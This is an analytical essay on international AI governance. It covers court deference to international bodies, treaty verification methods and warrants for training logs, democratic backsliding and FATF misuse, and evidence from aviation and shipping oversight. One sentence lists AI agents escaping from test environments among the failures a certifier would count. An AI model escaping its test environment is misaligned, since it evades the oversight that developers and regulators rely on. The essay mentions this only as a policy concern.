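A court can accept an international body's decisions as long as the body protects rights adequately. The German constitutional court developed this approach in two decisions known as *Solange* ("as long as"). In the first, in 1974, a trading company complained that it had lost a deposit under European farm rules because it had not exported all the maize its licence covered. The court found no violation, but said it would check European law against German rights as long as the European Community lacked a comparable catalogue of rights. In 1986, in a case about imported mushrooms, it decided that the European Court of Justice now gave substantially equal protection, and that it would stop checking as long as that remained true.

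The European Court of Human Rights adopted a similar approach, called equivalent-protection review, in *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005). A Turkish airline had leased an aircraft from Yugoslavia's national carrier, and Ireland impounded it in 1993 under a European regulation that carried out UN sanctions. The court presumed that Ireland had respected the airline's rights, since the regulation left Ireland no choice and the European Community protected rights about as well as the court would. An applicant can rebut this presumption by showing that the protection in their case was manifestly deficient. The airline failed to show this, although no one suspected it of evading the sanctions and it had lost most of a four-year lease because of the impoundment.

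That result shows that deference can harm an innocent party. But the condition gives an international body a reason to establish proper review, because courts will examine its decisions more closely if it doesn't. Courts would have little reason to defer to a new AI inspectorate with no independent reviewer.

Germany's constitutional court also limits which powers parliament may transfer. In its June 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, it reasoned that the right to vote for a parliament loses its value if that parliament has little left to decide. Germany therefore had to keep substantial control over criminal law, the use of police and military force, taxing and spending, social welfare, and cultural matters such as education and religion. The EU could not acquire the power to extend its own powers. The court approved the treaty but struck down part of an accompanying statute that gave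 parliament too small a role when governments used the treaty's simplified procedures to change EU powers. Parliament passed a new statute, and Germany ratified the treaty within three months of the judgment.

The judgment would probably allow Germany to join a treaty that let inspectors visit data centres or order a halt on fixed grounds. It would be much harder to reconcile with the draft treaty that would let a council of two countries amend the rules for every member.

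### What an AI inspector would read

An AI inspector's effect on rights depends largely on which records the inspector sees. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) survey the options. Ansari rates 20 technical methods by how close they are to use.

| Method | What it reads | Rights most affected | Readiness |
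|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owner, number and location of chips | Privacy, if it covers individuals | Possible now; remote location checks need more secure chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Chips, cabling, cameras and seals | Trade secrets; staff privacy | Possible now with the owner's or government's cooperation |
| Cloud and billing records | Customer, chip-hours, power and network use | Privacy; association | In commercial use |
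| Training-run records | Computing used, code, data and test results | Trade secrets; research and speech; users' privacy | Companies keep logs; secure ways to check them are immature |
| On-chip reporting | Operations performed, and possibly where | Privacy; speech, if it reaches ordinary computers | Needs years of development |

A registry of large chip clusters interferes least with rights, but customer records can be sensitive. Cloud companies may have to ask who owns a customer, who its key staff are and what it wants the computing for. The answers could reveal that researchers were working together before they had published anything. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court stopped a state from forcing a civil rights organisation to name its members, because exposure would deter people from joining. But American law often lets officials obtain business records from a third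 party without a warrant, although *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for detailed mobile phone location data. A customer might never learn that officials had read its records.

Software can also guess from power and network use whether chips are training a model. Ansari reports that such classifiers have reached 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to deceive them. They would also flag honest users. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 computing jobs are large training runs, and that the classifier is right about 95 per cent of each kind of job. It would flag 95 of the training runs and 495 of the other jobs, so about 84 per cent of its alarms would be false. Such an alarm might justify asking the operator about the job, but it would be poor grounds for a search.

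On-chip reporting could make many searches unnecessary. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but owners can reach the counters through the chip's software, and Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Putting such reporting in every computer would also be risky. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, favours hardware controls on openly available models, many of which now run on consumer machines, but lists civil liberties among the problems still to solve. Controls on home computers could let a government limit what people study or write.

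Several methods might let an inspector check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it, but demonstrations have been limited. One method, confidential computing, seals part of a processor so that approved software can work on data that even the machine's owner cannot read. Nvidia sells chips with this feature. However, in October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted the keys such systems rely on, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a government cheating in its own data centre would have.

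A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs for the training of a small image model with about 10 million parameters. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove, so 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger. An inspector could also re-run samples of a laboratory's work in a data centre that both sides trusted, but no such centre exists for rival powers. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature.

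Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Relying on access makes an early treaty more practical but also more intrusive, so the treaty would depend more heavily on warrants and confidentiality rules. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States previously rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concern about proprietary information.

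### A request for training logs

Suppose that Congress has passed an AI version of the 1998 Act, and a licensed laboratory in California has run 20,000 chips for 90 days, a total of 43.2 million chip-hours. The laboratory's declared jobs account for 41 million, and an international inspector asks for the logs to explain the rest. In the missing 2.2 million chip-hours, 2023-generation chips could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested. The gap could also be idle time and failed jobs, since 5 per cent would be unremarkable in a large data centre.

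The national regulator notifies the laboratory, which refuses consent. If the request is part of a routine inspection, the regulator applies for an administrative warrant and shows that the laboratory is subject to inspection and that the inspector followed the agreed procedure. If another country has accused the laboratory of secret training, the regulator needs probable cause, and a judge might reasonably decide that a 5 per cent gap is not enough. The regulator could then ask for less intrusive evidence, such as electricity records.

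Congress might try to avoid warrants by making access to logs a condition of the licence, but that would be legally risky. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because a hotel owner who refused could be arrested before any neutral person had reviewed the request. The court recognised an exception for closely regulated industries but said it had found only four, including mining and gun dealing. Licensed AI development might become the fifth, but drafters could not rely on that.

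The new statute would also have to mention training logs explicitly. The 1998 Act generally keeps research data from inspectors, and a training log is research data on almost any reading, so copying that exclusion would keep from inspectors the record they need.

Before redacting its logs, the laboratory gives the court a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete version, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the logs. The laboratory then blacks out staff names, customers' data, the training recipe and the results. The inspector can still see when each job ran, on how many chips and for how long. A security-cleared expert chosen by the judge reads the full version and checks that the blacked-out parts do not hide a second training run. The fingerprint cannot prove that the logs were originally accurate, so the inspector compares them with the chip registry and the electricity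 bills.

The laboratory appeals because it thinks even the timing of its jobs would help a competitor. The 1998 Act lets anyone subject to a search challenge the law's constitutionality, but it gave such cases priority in the courts only until the end of 2000. An AI statute would need permanent deadlines. If the warrant takes two days, the redaction a week, and the hearing and appeal three weeks, the inspector waits about 30 days. In that time, the laboratory's chips could perform another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as many as Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4.

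Delay does little harm when the dispute is about a finished run and the court has the logs under seal. For a run still in progress, the judge should be able to order a temporary pause if the regulator shows a serious danger, and to make the government compensate the laboratory if the suspicion proves unfounded. Penalties would also have to be higher than under the 1998 Act, which sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day for a company that obstructs an authorised inspection. A large AI developer could easily afford that. The Act also allows up to a year in prison for knowing obstruction, which would probably worry executives more.

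### States without independent courts

American and European courts have shown that a state can accept international inspection and sanctions without giving up judicial review. But those judges could rule against their own government and expect it to comply, and many people live in countries where judges cannot. Chinese courts, for example, have no power to strike down a statute as unconstitutional, and a laboratory in Shanghai would be unlikely to stop a search that the party leadership wanted.

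Inspections in such a country could still protect people abroad, since an inspector can count chips without a judge's help. But researchers and employees there would be at risk, because their government might use the treaty's records to find critics or punish anyone who spoke to an inspector. An official like the UN Ombudsperson could hear their complaints directly but could not keep them out of prison. Agreements with these governments should therefore rely as far as possible on chip counts, seals and power readings, and avoid lists of researchers. This would mean losing some evidence from interviews and whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be among the more effective methods.

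Governments can also misuse constitutional objections. In October 2021 Poland's constitutional tribunal, ruling on a request from the prime minister, declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. Five months earlier, the European Court of Human Rights had found that one of the tribunal's panels included an unlawfully appointed judge. Other countries cannot easily tell whether such a ruling is genuine or arranged by the government. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this problem by requiring a state that limits a challenge inspection on constitutional grounds to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. An AI treaty could add a deadline, after which other members could restrict chip exports to a state that had provided neither access nor an adequate substitute.

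## Do international bodies weaken democracy at home?

Governments can misuse international standards, just as they can misuse constitutional objections. For example, a government may cite a rule against terrorist financing when it restricts a charity that criticises it. Such a government already wanted to restrict rights and uses the international body as an excuse. People often confuse this with two other effects. Ministers negotiate in most international bodies, so membership can shift power from parliament to the executive. Membership can also take a decision away from the state, so that neither ministers nor parliament can change it alone. A remedy for one of these effects may do nothing about another. For instance, a parliamentary vote on ministers' negotiating aims gives little protection when the majority in parliament also wants to silence the government's critics.

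### Meyerrose's explanation of backsliding

*The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion* (Meyerrose, 2020) argues that membership of international organisations made democratic backsliding more likely in new democracies, even though many of the organisations were trying to promote democracy. Backsliding happens when elected officials weaken democratic institutions, often by legal means. Hungary joined the EU in 2004. Viktor Orbán's party won a parliamentary majority in 2010, and his government then removed constitutional checks on its power, reduced the independence of judges and changed the electoral system.

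Meyerrose thinks this happens partly because international organisations deal mainly with presidents, prime ministers and their officials, who gain money and influence that a young legislature lacks. Membership also settles many policies in advance. *Five Questions on the State of Democracy in Europe* (Meyerrose, 2024) points out that a country must adopt about 100,000 pages of rules to join the EU. Parties in a new democracy normally develop by arguing over such policies. If they cannot credibly offer a different economic policy, they compete over nationalism and identity instead. The resulting weak parties and legislature cannot restrain an ambitious leader.

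Meyerrose's *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In* (2026) extends the claim to established democracies. The manuscript of its main statistical chapter covers 81 countries that were at least minimally democratic in 1996, 62 of them new democracies. Meyerrose counted each country's memberships among 76 organisations and compared the count with the change in the country's V-Dem liberal democracy score (0 to 1) over the next five years, up to 2022. She allowed for income, growth, political polarisation, internal conflict and several other influences. She also allowed for each country's trend over the previous five years, because a country in trouble might join organisations in the hope of protecting its democracy.

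The clearest result concerned organisations with high "pooling", in which members make binding decisions by majority vote. In the Council of Europe, for example, two-thirds of the ministers' committee can bind the rest. Countries that belonged to more of these organisations saw more democratic backsliding over three, five and seven years. Meyerrose also looked at organisations whose own staff or judges can decide without the members' approval, and at organisations that cover many subjects. Membership of these was also linked to backsliding, but the link took about five years to appear in new democracies and seven when she included established ones.

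Other data in the chapter support her mechanism. After countries joined more high-pooling organisations, all five checks on the executive that she measured weakened, including investigation by the legislature. Membership of organisations that had independent powers or covered a wide range of subjects was associated with more similar party platforms. Mainstream parties lost votes, and nationalist and populist parties gained them.

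### How large the effect is

The manuscript seems to misstate the size of the effect. According to the manuscript, each additional organisation lowers a country's score over five years by 0.06 to 0.37, or 14 to 86 per cent of Hungary's whole decline from 2009 to 2022. That is hardly possible, because the average country belonged to about 20 high-pooling organisations and no country's score fell by more than 0.35 in five years. The numbers make sense if they are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values spread. In that case, belonging to about eight more high-pooling organisations is associated with a five-year change in score that is about 0.02 worse (0.30 × 0.07). One more organisation would account for less than 0.003, whereas Hungary's score fell by about 0.43.

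Even this small effect may not be causal. Countries choose which organisations to join, and international authority and backsliding both grew after the Cold War. Meyerrose used models that allow for differences between years and found little variation, but something she did not measure could still have caused both trends. *The International Context of Democratic Backsliding* (2023) considers one possible cause, the changes that the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001 brought to politics inside the powers that had promoted democracy abroad.

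Meyerrose found no detectable effect on backsliding from organisations that can make only non-binding decisions, or from those dealing with fairly technical subjects such as energy, health and transport. Organisations dealing with trade, welfare, military cooperation or foreign policy did have an effect. An AI body that published test methods would resemble the technical organisations. If it could also cut off a country's chip supply, it would be making trade and security policy, even if its founders described it as technical.

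### Regional organisations and new democracies

Earlier research gave more reason for hope. In *Democracy from Above* (2005), the American political scientist Jon Pevehouse found that new democracies tended to last longer when they belonged to regional organisations made up mostly of democracies. He argued that such an organisation discourages coups because it can suspend a member or end its benefits, which gives army officers and business leaders who might have supported a coup more reason to accept elections. In April 1996, for example, General Lino Oviedo defied an order from Paraguay's president to give up his command. Paraguay's partners in the trade bloc Mercosur backed the president, the attempt failed, and Mercosur soon adopted a rule that its members must be democracies.

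Poast and Urpelainen (2017) asked whether international organisations help by stopping fragile democracies from collapsing or by helping them become secure enough that collapse is unlikely. Nobody can directly observe which democracies are secure, so they estimated this with a statistical model, using data for 1965 to 2001. They also accounted for the fact that governments choose to join. Meyerrose counts their work among the studies that credit membership with making democracies more secure, a conclusion she disputes.

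Pevehouse and Meyerrose could still both be right, because they studied different dangers. Pevehouse looked at whether democracies survived, mostly during the Cold War, when soldiers were a common threat to them. Meyerrose looked at gradual decline after 1996, when the threat more often came from elected leaders. An organisation can recognise a coup within hours and suspend the country, but knowing when to punish an elected government that is changing one law at a time is much harder. When Meyerrose included autocracies and compared levels of democracy instead of later changes, she found that membership was associated with more democracy.

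### Governments that already wanted more power

Another explanation focuses more on who governs. Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023), in *The International Liberal Foundations of Democratic Backsliding*, studied 97 democracies from 1992 to 2021. They counted a country as backsliding if its electoral democracy score fell by at least 0.10 during a sustained decline. Countries more integrated into the international order backslid more, and the link was stronger where the governing party was "anti-pluralist", for instance because it denied its opponents' legitimacy.

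Hafner-Burton and Schneider suggest that trade, aid and investment give such a government money to reward its supporters, while it blames foreigners for whatever goes wrong. In a July 2023 version, they also argued that integration gives aspiring autocrats political cover, because other governments expect it to strengthen democracy eventually and hesitate to punish small abuses. They illustrate these mechanisms with Hungary but do not test them statistically.

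An organisation's effect on democracy also depends on its other members. Cottiero and Haggard (2022) found that membership of deeply authoritarian organisations is associated with a country becoming more autocratic. They also examined 29 of the most authoritarian regional organisations and found that these acted in ways harmful to democracy. An AI body in which authoritarian governments held most of the votes might therefore do more harm than one that merely included them.

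### What governments did with the rule on charities

The closest precedent for how governments could use an AI standard against their critics comes from the Financial Action Task Force, whose lists can make banks avoid a whole country. In October 2001 it told governments to review their laws on non-profit organisations, which it described as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. It did not at first make clear that most charities posed little risk, so a government could restrict all of them and say it was complying.

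In December 2020 Turkey passed Law 7262, officially to prevent the financing of weapons of mass destruction. FATF had criticised the country's controls a year earlier. The law let the interior minister suspend people from their posts in an association if prosecutors had charged them with terrorism offences, and it increased inspections of associations. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded in 2021 that parts of the law went beyond its stated purpose because they applied to every association, whatever its aims or record. FATF still put Turkey on its grey list that October.

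In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the transactions of 37 organisations and 20 individuals, including investigative journalists and human rights groups. It relied on powers it already had under the country's law against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council objected that the government was using these powers to intimidate critics.

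FATF had already narrowed the rule in June 2016, when, according to its record of amendments, it clarified which non-profit organisations governments should supervise. The Turkish and Serbian cases came later, so the clearer wording did not prevent them. In 2021 FATF reviewed the harmful side effects of its standards, including the undue targeting of non-profit organisations and the curtailment of human rights. Its *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) acknowledges that some of these problems had persisted despite the earlier amendments.

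In November 2023 FATF revised Recommendation 8 again. It now asks governments to identify which organisations fall under the rule, assess the risk and apply proportionate measures. The draft guidance allowed governments to do only outreach with low-risk organisations, according to The Hindu's *FATF trying to prevent overuse of counter-terror financing rules in non-profit sector*. FATF also gave examples of bad practice for the first time, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates best practices on combating the abuse of NPOs* (2023) reports. Philea's *Revision of FATF Recommendation 8 reflects asks of non-profit and philanthropy sector* welcomed the change, which had taken 22 years.

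FATF and its critics disagree about what caused the disproportionate measures. FATF's *Non-profit organisations* blames "misapplication and misinterpretation" of the rule. Solidarity Action Network reproduces a more candid passage from the 2021 review, in which commentators traced the harm to the standards themselves, their incorrect implementation, or both. *Good Intentions*, from the British security think tank RUSI, noted that some of the incorrect implementation might be deliberate and predicted that FATF would be unwilling to make the necessary reforms. The 2023 revision partly refutes that prediction. However, better wording helps mainly where officials misunderstood the rule, and a government that misused it on purpose can do so again.

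Neither the country cases nor FATF's review shows how much repression would have happened without the rule. Turkey had closed more than a thousand associations by emergency decree after the failed coup of July 2016, without needing FATF as a reason. The rule probably made repression easier to defend abroad more often than it caused repression.

| Effect | Source | What it examined | Main result |
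|---|---|---|---|
| Power moves from parliament to the executive | Meyerrose | Five ratings of legal and political checks on the executive | All five fell after countries joined more high-pooling organisations |
| Power moves from the state to the international body | Meyerrose | Differences between party platforms; tax revenue | Both fell with membership of organisations that cover many subjects |
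| Cover for governments that wanted to restrict rights | Hafner-Burton and Schneider | Backsliding under anti-pluralist and other governments | The link with integration was stronger under anti-pluralist governments |
| Cover for governments that wanted to restrict rights | FATF | Side effects of its own standards | Undue targeting of non-profit organisations; no estimate of how much the rule added |

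The evidence on power moving to international bodies is the least direct. Party platforms can become more alike for many reasons, such as voters moving towards the centre, and a government may cut taxes because it wants to.

### Whether lobbyists follow power upwards

Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argued that multilateral bodies can improve democracy by weakening special interests at home. Gartzke and Naoi reply that these groups may move their lobbying to the international body, where voters cannot remove the officials. They cite research on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. One study found that campaign contributions from banks influenced how members of the US Congress voted on IMF funding, and another found that private lenders influenced the conditions the IMF attached to its loans. Governments have also used foreign aid to buy votes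 at the International Whaling Commission.

Gartzke and Naoi also dispute the main historical example, the American trade law of 1934. It was a domestic law that led to agreements with one country at a time, so no multilateral body was involved, and consumers benefited only as a by-product of help for exporters.

In *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2011) reply that they never claimed the benefit was universal, and that their original article had criticised the UN Security Council's antiterrorism measures for spreading undemocratic norms. They defend the trade example by arguing that exporters in 1934, unlike lobbies that profit at the public's expense, shared the public's interests, because cheaper imports helped most people. But they concede that international bodies attract lobbying because they create winners and losers, and call this their critics'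 most important point. Neither side offered new data, and both wanted studies of particular bodies.

The concession applies strongly to AI certification, because a decision to certify a country could be worth billions to its developers, who would lobby both the assessors and the ministers who appoint them. Gartzke and Naoi note that a body whose rules redistribute little wealth attracts less lobbying but can also do little to restrain powerful companies. The same would be true of a certifier with no control over trade.

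### How parliaments supervise ministers abroad

If ministers gain power by negotiating out of sight, parliament can instruct them beforehand. Denmark has done this since it joined the European Community in 1973. Before a minister agrees to an important European law, the government presents its negotiating position to a parliamentary committee and may proceed only if no majority opposes it. The committee usually meets the minister shortly before the vote in Brussels, when it can still influence the outcome.

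Many parliaments have to wait until a treaty's text is final before they get a say. In Britain, the government must put most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. The House of Commons can vote repeatedly to delay ratification, but the government largely controls the timetable and doesn't have to arrange a vote. The rule covers only treaties, so it would not apply to an AI standards body that ministers founded by declaration.

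The United States closed part of this gap in 2022, when Congress extended an old reporting duty to significant non-binding agreements. The executive must now send Congress the texts of these agreements and publish most of them. The law does not let Congress veto an agreement, but Congress can at least question officials about what they have promised.

Meyerrose did not test procedures like these, but in her data, countries where different parties controlled the executive and the legislature did somewhat better over the following years. This suggests that legislators restrain ministers more when the ministers are from another party. The Danish method also suits Denmark partly because its governments often lack a majority. In Orbán's Hungary, a committee with a loyal majority would have approved almost any position. The opposition should therefore have some oversight rights of its own. Germany's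 constitution, for example, requires the Bundestag to open an inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one, and a law on AI oversight could give a similar minority the right to see the regulator's reports to the international body.

### AI standards that governments could misuse

A rule on user identification is probably the easiest to abuse. An international standard might ask cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing to train a dangerous model, and a government could use it to justify identifying everyone who talks to a chatbot. China already requires providers of AI-generated text, images and audio to verify who their users are. The standard should therefore set a computing threshold and give no support for identifying anyone who uses less, such as a student asking a chatbot about a banned book. If the threshold were 10²³ FLOP, a customer using 2023 chips at 4 ×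 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach it after about 69,000 chip-hours, which would cost nearly $140,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour.

Rules on what AI models may output carry a similar risk, because a ban on "harmful" or "destabilising" output could cover criticism of a government. Limiting the standard to grave dangers would help only if the standard also specified the assistance it forbids, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. Governments could still censor chatbots under such a standard, but they could not claim that the international body required it.

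Monitoring computing could repeat what happened in Serbia. A register of cloud customers, built to find secret training runs, would also show which newspapers and opposition groups rent computing and when. The regulator should need a court order to see a customer's records, and should notify the customer once that would no longer endanger an investigation. It should also publish the number of requests each year. Where courts are not independent, counting chips is still safer than collecting customer records.

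These limits mainly address governments that want an international excuse for restrictions at home, and they work only if assessors check for excessive controls as well as weak ones. An assessor under pressure to find weak controls has little reason to criticise strict ones. The body could give a state a worse rating for restrictions that go beyond the standard, and it could take evidence, including in private, from the people those restrictions affect. It should publish examples of abuse with the first edition of its rules. A determined government could still ignore a bad rating for censorship, so certified states should not have to supply it with tools for monitoring users.

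The shift of power to ministers requires different measures. The body should publish its drafts early enough for parliaments to discuss them, and disclose how each government voted. If it took binding decisions by majority, it would resemble the organisations for which Meyerrose found the strongest link with backsliding. A minister could then come back from a meeting and tell parliament that the matter was closed. Letting only national parliaments create new duties, as a certification law could, would reduce that risk.

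Limiting an international AI body to a short list of subjects would help keep other decisions with national voters. The aviation and shipping organisations that inspired certification each had authority over three policy areas in 2017, compared with an average of about eight among the organisations Meyerrose studied. But the World Trade Organization also covered only three, and its rules constrain national policy considerably. An AI body limited to catastrophic risks could constrain national policy as much if it defined those risks loosely, so any addition to its list should require a new vote in national parliaments.

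## Does checking states rather than firms reduce the risk?

Citizens have more reason to accept some loss of democratic control to an international AI body if the body makes disasters less likely. Supporters of certification expect outside assessment to make governments regulate better, and better regulation to make companies safer. Existing bodies provide fairly good evidence that assessment changes what governments do, but much less evidence that it makes anyone safer.

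### What treaties have achieved

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 224 statistical studies of whether treaties had achieved their aims. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to be combined, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no significant benefit.

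In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties outside trade and finance tended to have better results when they included penalties for breaking the rules, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. They found no such link for complaint, oversight or transparency procedures. This suggests that certification backed by trade restrictions is more promising than a body that only assesses states and publishes the results.

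The trade finding supports certification less than it seems to. Trager and colleagues cite research on treaties for the claim that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to work. But trade treaties give governments something their exporters already want. Their success does not show that governments would accept a burden partly for the benefit of foreigners, as a safety treaty that uses trade as a punishment would require.

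A lack of measurable benefit doesn't prove that a treaty did nothing, because researchers have studied some fields very little. Governments also choose which treaties to join, and may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour, which signing it is very unlikely to have caused directly. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

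The timing of the effects is less encouraging for certification. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that studies found much smaller effects when they measured from ratification rather than signature, and none when they measured from entry into force. Public attention during negotiations may therefore matter more than the legal duties that follow. An AI regulator would have to keep inspecting companies for years after that attention faded.

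### New laws and their results

The closest test of certification is FATF, the anti-money-laundering body whose lists make banks wary of whole countries. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing led international banks to move money out of the listed countries and significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, reviews Morse's later book, which includes case studies of Thailand and the Philippines, where domestic groups mobilised in support of new laws. Such groups often include local banks, because a listing raises their costs.

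Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that after FATF puts a country on its grey list, inflows of bank money and capital fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the lists had this effect, partly, Lagarda and Verastegui think, because they used annual data, which can hide a sudden change. Removing a country from the list restored only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, they found. An AI certifier could cause similar lasting damage if chip suppliers were slow to return after a country had corrected its failings.

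None of this shows that criminals move less money. Zerden points out that Morse did not test this, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not measure it either. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* describes a preliminary analysis in which terrorism was still increasing three years after a country's listing. But weak institutions can both attract terrorists and lead to a listing, so the analysis is poor evidence of the listing's effect.

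FATF's own figures show a wide gap between law and practice. Its 2022 report on effectiveness and compliance found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put FATF's recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Yet 97 per cent of the 120 countries FATF had assessed for results were rated only low or moderate at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering.

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients establish who their customers are, as they should under international standards. Posing as customers, they wrote to thousands of these firms in more than 180 countries and asked for a company whose owner could remain anonymous. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification, and firms in rich countries such as the United States did worse than those in tax havens.

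An AI certifier could use the same method. Its staff might give a false name, try to rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and record how many cloud companies noticed. This would test whether a national regulator's rules work in practice, without revealing any developer's secrets.

### Aviation audits and accidents

Aviation should provide better evidence, because a crash is harder to hide than a suspicious payment. The statistician Arnold Barnett calculates that a passenger's risk of death fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. But ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, began its universal audits only in 1999, and aircraft, navigation and pilot training improved throughout the period. Trager and colleagues accept that much of the direct effect on safety comes from national regulators, airlines and airports rather than from ICAO.

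Countries with weak regulators tend to have worse accident records. They also tend to be poorer, with older aircraft and worse-equipped airports, so a simple comparison cannot isolate the effect of oversight.

Because crashes are rare, the effect of a restriction on one country's airlines is even harder to measure. Suppose a country's airlines make 200,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per 2 million flights, or one every ten years on average. If the United States downgraded the country's regulator for two years and this immediately halved the risk, the expected number of fatal accidents in that period would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The most likely outcome would be no fatal accidents, with or without the improvement.

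An AI certifier would also have to judge its own work by counting lesser failures, because it could not wait for enough disasters. These failures could include agents escaping from test environments, thefts of models and incidents that developers did not report.

Indonesia's experience shows both the value and a weakness of assessing states. After a series of crashes, the American regulator, the FAA, downgraded Indonesia's safety oversight rating in 2007, and the European Union banned all the country's airlines. Indonesia improved its oversight, and by June 2018 the FAA had restored its rating and the EU had fully lifted its ban. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. The following March another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

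Flight-control software played a central part in both the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, though poor maintenance also contributed to the first. The FAA had approved the aircraft after delegating much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees, and other countries had relied heavily on that approval. The FAA graded other countries' regulators, yet it had made the most consequential mistake itself. The same could happen with AI, because smaller countries would probably trust American regulators' judgement of American models. An international certifier should therefore examine the most respected national regulators especially closely, since their errors would spread furthest.

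### How shipowners choose their regulator

A shipowner can decide which country's safety law applies to a ship by choosing where to register it. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, most of it owned by foreigners. Trade unions call these registrations flags of convenience. The registries earn fees from shipowners, which gives them a reason to be lenient. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil, polluting the coast of people who had no say in Liberian law.

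In the 1982 Paris Memorandum, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. Members now publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often inspectors detain ships flying them. They can also ban repeat offenders. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent many years on the white list, so a registry can attract foreign owners without being careless. Pierre Cariou and colleagues studied Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found that ships generally had fewer deficiencies at their next inspection. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because an unusually bad result is often followed by a more ordinary one.

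Other owners moved their ships to registries with more lenient rules. After Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, many old tankers switched to registries such as Gabon's, and some used flags that no government had granted them. A tanker that never enters a European port can avoid European inspectors.

The Paris Memorandum worked partly because inspectors examined ships directly and used each flag state's record to decide which ones to inspect. A certifier that only read regulators' files would lack this direct check. Importing countries could do some of the checking by testing models offered to their customers, but they could not test unreleased models.

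### Twenty regulators

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much certification might achieve if it did improve regulators. Suppose that 20 states host AI developers and that each has a 2 per cent chance per year of a serious oversight failure, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If one lax state's chance is 20 per cent instead, the chance of at least one failure rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁹ × 0.8, or about 45.5 per cent.

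Persuading the lax state to match the others would bring the total back to 33 per cent. Halving the risk in the other 19 states, while the lax one stayed outside the scheme, would bring it to about 34 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁹ × 0.8). Certification could therefore be worth having even if the worst state never joined, provided the states that did join still created enough risk between them. In the earlier example of nine strict states and one lax one, improving the strict states achieved little because they had little risk left to remove.

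These figures assume failures are independent, but states would probably use similar tests and buy similar chips. Suppose each of the 20 ordinary states has its own 1 per cent risk of failure, and a shared test has a 1 per cent risk of an error that would make them all fail together. Each state's total risk is still almost 2 per cent. The chance of at least one failure falls to about 19 per cent (1 − 0.99²¹), but the chance that all 20 fail together rises from practically zero to about 1 per cent.

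This would be an improvement if a single failure anywhere could do all the damage, but it would be worse if countries needed working regulators elsewhere to contain a failure, as when other governments grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. Failures can also spread. Thieves who stole a model from one state could use it to attack another, which would raise the second state's risk above 2 per cent. A common standard makes states more likely to share the same mistakes, so a certifier should let them use different tests to reach the same result.

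### What makes AI harder to control

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which anyone who obtains them can copy. Trager and colleagues thought that determined governments, and perhaps others, could steal a model. Running a stolen model takes far less computing than training one. A certified state might therefore license a model carefully and still lose it to a state with no rules. Certifiers can reduce this risk by checking whether regulators test developers' security, and controls on chips would limit how many copies a thief could run. These measures don't help once a developer has published a model's weights, because no later order can recall every copy. The regulator has to assess such a model before publication.

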